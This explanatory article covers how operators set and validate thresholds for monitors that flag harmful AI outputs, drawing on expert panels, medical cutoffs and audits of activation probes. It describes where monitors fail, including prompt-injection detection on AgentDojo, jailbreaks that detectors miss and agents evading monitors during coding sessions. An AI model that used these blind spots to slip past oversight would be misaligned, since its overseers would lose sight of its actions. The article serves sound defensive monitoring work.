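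Percentage agreement is also a poor measure of consensus on a threshold, because a threshold can take any value on the score's scale. For ratings of that kind, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports means and distributions and doesn't declare consensus.

### The Angoff method

The Angoff method, developed for exams and named after the American testing researcher William Angoff, produces a numerical threshold directly. Judges picture a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these scores across judges is the pass mark.

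To adapt this to a monitor, suppose a language model reads each transcript and estimates the probability that each of 20 warning signs is present, such as the agent deleting a log. The monitor adds up the probabilities to get a score between 0 and 20. A panel could then set the threshold as follows:

1. The judges agree on a description of a borderline transcript, one that only just deserves a reviewer's time.
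2. Working alone, each judge estimates what probability the monitor would give each warning sign in such a transcript.
3. Each judge adds up the 20 estimates to get a cut score.
4. The organiser averages the cut scores.

Suppose eight judges arrive at 9.5, 10.5, 11, 11.5, 12, 12.5, 13 and 16. The mean is 12.0 and the standard deviation is 1.96, so the standard error is 1.96/√8, or 0.69. A 95% confidence interval for the mean, using the *t* distribution because the panel is small, runs from 10.4 to 13.6.

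The rate of false flags varies widely across that range. If the upper tail of scores for normal outputs matches a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 3, a threshold of 12.0 flags 1.0% of normal outputs, while the two ends of the interval flag 3.7% and 0.2%. In the running example, those rates produce 37,000 and 2,000 false flags a day. Halving the standard error would take about 32 judges.

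Letting the judges discuss their answers can make the result look more precise than it is. If the judge who said 16 moves to 13 after seeing the others' scores, the standard error falls to 0.44. The judge may have learned something from the others' reasons, or may have wanted to fit in. Either way, the eight estimates are no longer independent, so the standard error formula does not apply.

Showing the panel the effect of each threshold is more useful. Exam boards often tell judges how many candidates would fail at a proposed pass mark. An operator could likewise show how many outputs each threshold would flag per day, with a few examples from just above and below it.

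Few examples of either method have been published in AI monitoring. Recent Delphi studies have mostly dealt with which risks matter or what to measure. For example, *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026) used three rounds to assess performance measures for AI-assisted robots that remove blood clots. The Angoff method seems to be used even less in AI evaluation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) used a less formal panel, in which three experts scored medical benchmarks for language models and settled uncertain scores by discussion and majority vote at weekly meetings. This is much quicker than a Delphi study, but it does nothing to prevent one persuasive member from swaying the others.

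### From risk tolerance to a threshold

In December 2024, Sarmah and colleagues at the investment company BlackRock published a procedure that starts with stakeholders' tolerance for errors. They adapted it from the way banks manage the risks of their statistical models. An organisation following it first lists what could go wrong in its particular use of a language model, including legal, financial and reputational harm. It then works out how much of that risk its stakeholders will accept. The researchers suggest offering stakeholders hypothetical trade-offs between accuracy and errors and fitting a curve to their choices, as behavioural economists do. They also suggest a questionnaire, although they acknowledge that questionnaires have weaknesses.

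The organisation next turns the stakeholders' answer into a statistical target. In the researchers' example, stakeholders who accept 5% hallucinations need a 95% confidence level. The organisation then collects model outputs that people have labelled as hallucinated or not, finds the threshold that meets the target on part of the data, and checks it on the rest.

Sarmah and colleagues tried this on 7,703 answers from HaluBench, a public dataset. Three software libraries scored how faithfully each answer stuck to its source text. A high score is good here, so the monitor flags answers *below* the threshold. With one library, UpTrain, a method based on recall gave these results:

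| Confidence level | Threshold | Faithful answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 93% |
| 95% | 0.33 | 96% |
| 97.5% | 0 | 100% |

At a threshold of zero, the monitor lets every answer through. The researchers attribute such results to the methods' limited ability to separate good answers from bad ones, but the table also shows a problem with how risk tolerance was converted into a target. The stakeholders set a limit on hallucinations, while recall here measures the share of *faithful* answers that pass. Stakeholders who become more cautious and ask for 97.5% instead of 80% therefore get a more lenient monitor. An organisation can avoid this by setting separate limits on the share of harmful outputs missed and the share of normal outputs flagged. If it can say how many needless reviews it would accept to avoid one missed harm, it can calculate the cutoff directly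 from the cost formula.

A version based on conformal prediction was more informative, but it often couldn't rule out either label. This happened for about 63% of answers with UpTrain at the 90% level, and for all answers with another library, RAGAS, at the 99% level.

Sarmah and colleagues left the choice of a method for measuring risk tolerance to future work, and there is little sign that anyone has done that work since. In their 2026 evaluation, Goehausen and Sousa chose a maximum false-positive rate of 1% themselves, without measuring risk tolerance, and looked for the threshold with the best F1 score within that limit.

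### What the experts have seen

Experts on monitoring have usually spent much of their time on flagged cases. In the running example, 0.8% of flagged outputs are harmful, about 80 times the share in all traffic. A reviewer who relies on that experience could greatly overestimate the base rate, and in the earlier cost example, even a tenfold overestimate made the monitor worse than having no monitor. Such a reviewer has also never seen the harmful outputs that the monitor missed, so a panel of them may picture a borderline case that resembles the ones the monitor already catches.

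Reading random outputs corrects this only slowly. Someone who read 25,000 in a year would see 2.5 harmful ones on average and have an 8% chance of seeing none. Two careful readers could finish the year with quite different impressions of how common harmful outputs are.

The tail is even harder to judge when scores are skewed. An expert who assumes a bell curve when extrapolating from typical scores makes the same mistake as the normal-curve rule. That rule raised 17 times as many false alarms as intended on lognormal scores when the target rate was 0.1%.

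People also like round numbers, but rounding a threshold can have a large effect in the tail. If normal scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean flags 0.62% of normal outputs, and rounding it up to 3 cuts that to 0.13%. The monitor would also miss more harmful outputs.

A panel can be as unrepresentative as a calibration sample. Eight people from one safety team may have read the same incident reports and trained on the same examples. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their average is only as reliable as that of 1.8 independent judges, and adding more people like them can never raise this above 2. The standard error doesn't include the error they share, because it measures only how much the judges differ from each other. Different panels can also set different thresholds. Gounden and Moodley note that the American Diabetes Association puts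 the upper end of normal fasting blood sugar at 5.6 mmol/L, while the World Health Organization (WHO) puts it at 6.1.

Still, judgement may be the only basis for a threshold when a harm has never happened or is too rare to count. The same is true of many medical tests. Hamid, Atenafu and colleagues (2021) note in *Reference intervals for hemoglobin and mean corpuscular volume* that the studies of patients' outcomes needed to set the best decision limits often don't exist. Replacing the panel with a percentile wouldn't remove the judgement, because someone would still have to choose the percentile and decide what counts as normal.

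A panel can make its judgement easy to check by recording each member's estimate and reasons, and by predicting what share of normal outputs the threshold will flag. The organiser can also ask members questions with known answers, such as what share of last month's outputs scored above 10. If their answers are badly wrong, their estimates of unmeasured quantities deserve less trust.

### Checking the limits for anaemia

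Anaemia is a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In 1968, WHO experts decided that doctors should diagnose it when haemoglobin is below 110 g/L in young children, 120 g/L in non-pregnant women and 130 g/L in men. Addo, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Hemoglobin Cutoff Levels to Define Anemia Among Healthy Individuals*, quote the experts as writing that "over 95% of normal individuals are believed" to have levels above these limits. This was a prediction about percentiles, so later researchers could test it.

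Little evidence supported the expert consensus on haemoglobin cutoffs for anaemia. WHO's *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024) lists four published references and one set of unpublished observations behind it. According to *Haemoglobin thresholds to define anaemia in a national sample of healthy children*, these sources covered mostly white adults in North America and Europe. Accounts differ on whether they included any children.

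Addo and colleagues tested the prediction on household surveys from more than 20 countries. They kept only people whose blood tests showed no inflammation, iron deficiency or vitamin A deficiency, and no malaria where the survey had tested for it. Among these apparently healthy people, 23.4% of young children and 13.0% of women were below the WHO limits, instead of at most 5%. The 5th percentile also varied widely between countries. For children, it ranged from 79 g/L in Pakistan to 112 g/L in the United States.

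*Haemoglobin thresholds to define anaemia from age 6 months to 65 years* (2024) reached a very different result by defining health more strictly. Braat, Fielding and colleagues also excluded people with recent or chronic illness, people taking medication, smokers and people with obesity, where the data allowed. In one American survey, this left 1,663 of 19,346 adults. The table compares the two sets of 5th percentiles with the WHO limits, all in g/L. Addo and colleagues calculated one figure for all children from 6 to 59 months.

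| Group | WHO limit before 2024 | Addo and colleagues | Braat and colleagues | WHO limit from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 6–23 months | 110 | 96.5 | 104.4 | 105 |
| Children, 24–59 months | 110 | 96.5 | 110.2 | 110 |
| Women, not pregnant | 120 | 108.1 | 119.7 | 120 |
| Men | 130 | – | 134.9 | 130 |

On the stricter definition, the 1968 experts were nearly right about women and older preschool children. Braat and colleagues argue that surveys in poorer countries include many people with undetected or recent infections, which lower haemoglobin. Including them would lower the 5th percentile, much as unlabelled harmful cases distort a monitor's threshold. But strict exclusions can remove healthy people who live where illness is common.

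Other evidence is mixed. Addo and colleagues studied a blood marker that rises when the body makes more red blood cells, and found a turning point at a haemoglobin of 96 g/L for children and 110 g/L for women, close to their lower percentiles. But Hamid and colleagues cite earlier work in which children with a haemoglobin of 110 g/L could have iron stores far below the usual limit for deficiency. Lowering the haemoglobin limit for children might therefore miss some who need treatment.

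WHO wanted to base its haemoglobin limits for anaemia on health outcomes, but it didn't have the evidence to do this for every group. Its panel used percentiles instead and chose the 5th over the 2.5th to catch more people with underlying conditions, accepting that 5% of healthy people would be wrongly diagnosed. It left data from lower-income settings out of the main analysis because it couldn't rule out the effects of infection. It lowered the limit for the youngest children. For men, the data suggested 135 g/L, but the panel kept 130 g/L because the evidence was uncertain and a higher limit might lead to programmes giving men iron supplements.

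Checking the consensus against data still required expert judgement. The panel no longer had to guess the percentile, but it had to decide who was healthy and whether the consequences justified a change. An operator who tests a panel's prediction that "at most 1% of normal tasks will score above 12" will similarly have to decide which tasks are normal.

### Ranking cases instead of setting a threshold

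Reviewers can sometimes do without a fixed threshold by starting with the highest-scoring case and working down the list. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes the adoption of this approach by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group (unrelated to the Delphi method). The group checks up to 5 million data points a day for disease outbreaks and reporting errors.

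The group first tried alerts based on how many standard deviations a value lay from its recent average. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, so reviewers gave up on them and searched the data by hand. The researchers didn't want to retune the thresholds, because people tend to tune alerts to catch the kinds of anomaly they already know about. On a quiet day, reviewers also couldn't tell whether there were no anomalies or the threshold was wrong.

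The new system ranks data by how far they depart from expectations, and reviewers decide each day how far down the list to go. In a three-month trial, they recorded events 54 times as fast as when they searched by hand, which they had been doing after abandoning the alerts. The trial therefore doesn't show how ranking compares with a well-chosen threshold. Some of the gain came from a better interface with maps and filters. The full system was five or six times as fast as a bare ranked list, which suggests that ranking alone made reviewers roughly ten times as fast. The trial had only three reviewers and didn't measure how many events they missed.

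Ranking works for a monitor whose flags are reviewed by people. A monitor that has to block an output before the user sees it still needs a threshold, because it can't wait for the rest of the day's scores. Even with human reviewers, the point where they stop reading acts as a threshold, which depends on how much time they have.

Suppose reviewers in the running example read the 500 highest-scoring outputs each day, and harmful outputs score on average three standard deviations above normal ones. The reviewers would find about 38 of the 100 harmful outputs. If harmful outputs rose to 1,000 a day, they would find about 300 by reading the top 500. If they instead read every output above a threshold fixed at the lowest score they had originally reviewed, they would find about 380 but would have to read about 840 outputs.

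## Validating a threshold before and during deployment

Before relying on a threshold, an operator needs to know whether it was set using enough independent normal cases, whether it catches enough harmful cases, and whether it still works on deployment data. A threshold can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it can keep false alarms within the target but catch almost no harmful cases, or do well in testing but then overwhelm reviewers with false alarms in deployment.

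### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao put monitors through all three checks in four settings. In each one, a monitor that reads the visible text competed with a probe that reads activations and with a joint monitor that combines the two. The thresholds came from normal cases and the Beta result described earlier, with 95% confidence in a false-positive rate (FPR) of at most 5% or 10%. Gao fixed them before scoring the test cases, and also required in advance that a monitor detect at least 80% of the cases it was looking for. The joint monitors gave these results:

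| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Normal calibration cases | AUROC | FPR and detection, 5% target | FPR and detection, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a prompt is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an attacker's hidden instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
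| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent using business software will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

None of them reached 80% detection. On the high-stakes prompts, the small calibration sample was partly responsible. With 69 normal cases, the only threshold that gives 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5% is the highest score among them, which on average only 1.4% of new normal cases exceed. A larger sample would have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. The refusal data had enough normal cases, but later assigning more of them to calibration didn't raise detection to 80%, because the monitor didn't separate the highest-scoring normal requests from the ones the model would refuse.

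On AgentDojo, the thresholds for a 10% target flagged 14 of 75 normal test cases (18.7%) with the probe and 15 (20.0%) with each of the other two monitors. The mismatch is worse than the 10% target suggests, because each threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so only about 4 of the 75 cases should have exceeded it. Gao calculates that 14 or more would do so by chance only 0.17% of the time. This assumes the cases are independent, but cases built around the same user task may be correlated, which would make the result less surprising. Still, the calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark and model, and differed mainly in the tasks the user had set.

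The AgentDojo probe that had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 harmful cases is a different monitor, which averages activations over the whole request. The exact 95% interval for its detection rate is 0% to 9%, so the rate is low even allowing for the small sample. At the 10% setting, it caught 4 of the 38.

These results depend heavily on the alarm unit, which here was a case made up of ten attempts at the same task. The monitor raised alarms based on its highest score across those attempts. When Gao recalibrated using only one attempt per case, the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% setting rose from 5% to 36%, although only 14 harmful cases remained. Repeating this with each of the ten attempts in turn gave detection rates between 5% and 94% at the 10% setting. An operator whose agent tries each task once can't reuse a threshold or a conclusion about a monitor from a test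 with ten attempts per case.

For ST-WebAgentBench, the 23 normal cases were too few for either target, so the procedure set the threshold to infinity, which disabled monitoring. A dashboard that showed only the false positive rate (FPR) would still display 0%, because nothing was flagged.

Gao is the only author, the test sets are small, both agent tests used the same open model with 7 billion parameters, and the four settings are not a random sample of monitors. The audit can therefore show that a monitor with a high AUROC may have a useless threshold, but not how often this happens. Its main strength is in the two agent tests, for which Gao fixed the plan in advance, kept failed runs and reported unwelcome results. The analyses of high-stakes prompts and refusals are weaker in this respect because results on those datasets were already known. Other researchers can recompute the figures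 from the saved scores, but would have to rerun the agents to check the scores themselves.

### Freezing the threshold before the test

An operator who chooses the threshold that performs best on the test data will usually overestimate how well it works, as happened with the cutoffs for depression questionnaires. To avoid this, they write down the detector's version, the aggregation rule, the alarm unit, the threshold and the result that would count as a pass before opening the test data. They then run the test once and report every case, including runs that crashed. If the threshold fails and they adjust it, the test data become calibration data, and they need a fresh test set for the new threshold.

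Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (*The Threshold Paradox*, 2026) measured what happens without this discipline, using photographs of factory products with and without defects. A detector called Dinomaly was 98% accurate when they chose its threshold using the test labels, but only 79% accurate when they set the threshold at the 97.5th percentile of scores from normal training images. The detector still caught practically every defect, so almost all the errors were false alarms. The published figures imply that it flagged well over half of the normal images.

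Choosing the threshold on test labels probably explains only part of that gap, because Dinomaly also gave lower scores to its training images than to new normal images, which made the threshold too low. The researchers' own detector fell only from 97% to 95%. They also found visibly defective products that the dataset labels as good, such as a hazelnut with a cracked shell. If a threshold is tuned to those labels, missing these defects counts as correct.

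### How precisely a test measures the false-positive rate

If a frozen threshold flags 10 of 1,000 independent normal cases, the measured FPR is 1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. A true rate of 1.8% would produce 10 or fewer flags in only about 2.5% of samples this size, and a true rate of 0.5% would produce 10 or more equally rarely. A threshold intended to have a 1% FPR could therefore be producing nearly twice as many false alarms as intended.

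To show with 95% confidence that its FPR is at most 1%, a threshold must flag no more than 4 of 1,000 normal cases. A threshold with a true FPR of 0.5% would pass this test only 44% of the time. With 3,000 cases, the limit is 20 flags, and the same threshold would pass about 92% of the time. A test set large enough to reject bad thresholds can therefore still be so small that good ones often fail.

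Repeating the calibration on different samples shows how much the threshold depends on the sample used. Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, did this for a detector of watermarks, which are statistical patterns embedded in a model's choice of words. For each of 20 random splits of 1,000 unwatermarked answers, they used 200 answers to set a threshold for a nominal 5% false positive rate and measured the actual rate on the other 800. The actual rate averaged 4.8% but ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. The detection rate averaged 78%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

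For samples of this size, the Beta result and the chance error in the 800 test cases together predict a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points in the FPR, close to the 1.8 that Samaraweera and Shekhar observed. Even with nothing wrong with the data, 200 cases are too few to set a 5% threshold precisely. Because all 1,000 answers came from one dataset, the splits also couldn't reveal a mismatch with deployment. An operator can use such splits to decide how many normal cases to collect, but keeping the split with the best detection rate would be another way of choosing the threshold on test data.

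### Detection by type of harm

An average detection rate of 80% could mean that a monitor always catches eight kinds of harm and always misses two. Tehabsim and colleagues found a family of jailbreaks that a detector missed almost completely despite a high AUROC. Operators should therefore report the detection rate separately for each kind of harm. A small sample can reveal a complete failure. If the monitor catches none of 20 cases of one kind, its detection rate for that kind is probably below 17%.

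When labelled harmful cases helped to set the threshold, the operator should also test it on kinds of harm that those cases did not include. Cools and colleagues did this with defects. For ceramic tiles, a threshold chosen with every available kind of defect made no errors. When they left out two similar kinds of surface damage and chose the threshold again, it missed 28 of 30 defects. The detector and its scores were the same, so the threshold alone caused the misses. In another experiment, they chose a threshold for leather using only a tenth of the defective samples, and it missed 30 of 92 defects.

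The paper describes choosing thresholds by maximising AUROC, but AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the rule was presumably to pick the best point on the ROC curve. Whatever the exact rule, an operator can repeat the test by removing one known kind of harm at a time. A percentile threshold won't change, because it is set using only normal cases, but the test is still worth running if the detector was trained on harmful examples.

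### Decisions near the threshold

Operators often replace a detector with a cheaper version whose scores are nearly the same. Outputs that scored close to the threshold are the most likely to get a different decision, and an overall comparison can hide these changes. For example, two detectors that each flag 1% of normal outputs, but never the same ones, still agree on 98% of normal outputs.

Chen and Yu (2026), in *A Calibration-Referenced Protocol for Measuring Decision Stability under Reference Bank Compression*, studied a detector of factory defects that compares each image with a stored bank of examples. They compressed the bank to about 1% of its size and set a new threshold with a nominal 1% false-positive rate. On one dataset, decisions changed for 1.3% of normal images, but for 28% of the fifth of defective images that had scored closest to the old threshold.

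Chen and Yu judge the size of compression's effect by comparing it with that of recalibration alone. They keep the detector fixed, set the threshold 200 times using different samples of 32 normal images, and count how many decisions each threshold changes relative to one based on the whole pool. If compression changes fewer decisions than the median recalibration, its effect is no larger than the variation typically caused by the choice of calibration sample.

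That standard works only if the comparison includes harmful cases. The researchers tried choosing the smallest compressed bank that met it on normal images. On one dataset, the chosen banks changed 0.2% of decisions on normal images and 27% of those on defective images near the threshold. In one run with metal nuts, no decisions changed on the normal images set aside for this check, but 71 of 109 changed on the test images. A threshold based on 32 images is very unstable, so a monitor calibrated on thousands of outputs should change less. The operator can check this by scoring the same normal and harmful outputs with both versions and counting changed decisions separately at each distance from the threshold.

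### Auditing unflagged outputs

Once the monitor is running, reviews of flagged outputs can't reveal what it misses, so reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged ones.

In the running example, about 990,000 of the assistant's million daily outputs go unflagged. Suppose reviewers can check 500 of them a day, and 16 of the 20 daily misses are among the 90,000 outputs just below the threshold. With a simple random sample, reviewers would find a missed case about once every 100 days. If they instead took 450 outputs from the band just below the threshold and 50 from the rest, they would find one about every 12 days.

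When the operator estimates the total number of misses, each harmful output found in the band adds 200 to the estimate, and each one found among the remaining 900,000 outputs adds 18,000. Because a single discovery among the 900,000 changes the estimate so much, it is better to treat it as a reason to search for similar outputs than to trust the estimate.

Reviewers will miss some harmful outputs. The operator can measure how often by adding known harmful examples to the queue and mixing flagged with unflagged outputs, so that reviewers don't know what to expect. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the planted examples, the number of harmful outputs that went unflagged is probably higher than the audit suggests.

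Audits find missed cases much faster when harm is common. With the 1.9% base rate of severe monitor evasion in coding sessions and the same 80% detection rate, 500 random checks a day would find about two missed cases daily. In the running example, it would take about 75 days to complete the 37,000 clean checks needed to show that the monitor catches at least half of all harm. The result is meaningful only if the assistant, the monitor and the kinds of harm stay much the same during that time.

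### Watching the flag rate

A control chart plots a measurement over time and signals when it leaves its usual range, often three standard deviations either side of the average. The running example averages 10,079 flags a day. If outputs were independent, the standard deviation would be about 100, and the limits would be roughly 9,780 and 10,380. Real traffic varies more because weekends differ from weekdays and one user can produce many similar outputs, so limits based on the variation across past weeks are more realistic.

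A chart that looks at each day separately is slow to notice a small but lasting rise. Testing every day whether the rate has changed, at the usual 5% level, isn't a solution, because a month of such tests has a 79% chance of at least one false signal. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a sequential method designed for repeated looks. The operator calculates

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − 0.5)

where *z*ₜ is the number of standard deviations by which day *t* exceeds the average, and investigates when *C*ₜ passes 5. Small excesses accumulate, while ordinary days pull the sum back towards zero. If days are independent and follow a bell curve, a stable monitor gives a false signal about once in 930 days. When the rate rises by one standard deviation, the CUSUM takes about 10 days on average to signal, compared with 44 for a chart with a limit at three standard deviations. A second sum can track falls,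 which might mean that part of the monitor has stopped working.

Neither method reliably detects a change in what the monitor flags. Suppose the mix of traffic changes and a new kind of harm appears that the detector recognises less often:

| Flags per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chats | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless coding tasks | 4,999 | 8,039 |
| Harmful outputs | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 10,079 | 10,079 |

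The flag rate is the same, but the monitor catches half as many harmful outputs, and people who write code see far more false alarms. Even if harmless traffic had not changed, losing 40 detections would change the total number of flags by less than half a standard deviation.

The operator therefore needs a separate chart for each product or kind of task, and another for flags that reviewers confirm as harmful. The chart of confirmed flags is much more sensitive to changes. If reviewers check every flag and confirm an average of 80 a day, chance variation has a standard deviation of about 9, so a fall to 40 would stand out immediately.

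A fall in confirmed flags could also mean that harm has become rarer. Rescoring a fixed set of known harmful outputs each week helps to distinguish this from a change in the detector. If their scores have dropped, something in the detector has changed. If they haven't, harm may have become rarer or taken a form the detector misses, and only an audit of unflagged outputs can show which.

### When to recalibrate

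Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, tested how well thresholds work on later data, using measurements from computer systems such as error counts and response times. They trained detectors and set thresholds on the earliest 70% of each series, then tested them on the rest. Their score is 100 for an ideal detector, 0 for one that never raises an alarm, and negative when false alarms outweigh detections.

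On one simulated workload, four neural networks scored between −3,235 and −8,292, while Isolation Forest, a simpler method, scored 47. The researchers attribute failures of this kind to normal data that had drifted from the training data. The experiment can't distinguish an outdated threshold from an outdated detector, because both came from the earlier period. But it shows that drift can make one detector's alarms unreliable without affecting another's as badly, so an operator can't assume that a threshold still works because a different monitor's does.

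Waiting for a chart to signal is unnecessary when the operator already knows that something has changed:

| Change | Why the old threshold may fail | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the AI model | Normal outputs change, and a probe also reads different activations | Collect new normal cases, and test whether a probe needs retraining |
| New system prompt or tools | Tasks become longer or take a different form | Recalibrate on whole tasks from the new configuration |
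| New detector, or new instructions for a model that acts as detector | Every score can change | Recalibrate, then compare decisions near the threshold |
| New users, language or product | The mix of normal outputs changes | Check the FPR in the new group separately |

The safest time to recheck a threshold for an updated model is before the update reaches all users. The operator can release the new version to a small share of users and record what the old threshold would flag. If the threshold has to change, the operator needs one set of new normal cases to set it and a separate set to test it. Reusing one test set after every update gradually turns it into calibration data, because the operator keeps the changes that happen to do well on it.

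### What official guidance asks for

Official documents from 2025 and 2026 call for organisations to monitor AI systems after release, but they don't specify which thresholds to use. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) summarised three workshops and a review of 87 papers in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They list "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap in current practice. Workshop participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction when performance departs from its baseline, but the entry on this gap contains no suggested values. Rao and colleagues also report that correct labels for deployment data are often late, expensive or unavailable, which limits how well anyone can measure detection rates.

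The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI in medical devices. It asked what should trigger closer assessment of a device and how organisations define a decline in performance. The document states that it is not guidance, even in draft, and it proposes no limits. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still complies with the law. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, but the article sets no false-positive rate, detection rate or sample size. The original wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. According to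 a commentary on the amended *Article 72*, the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.
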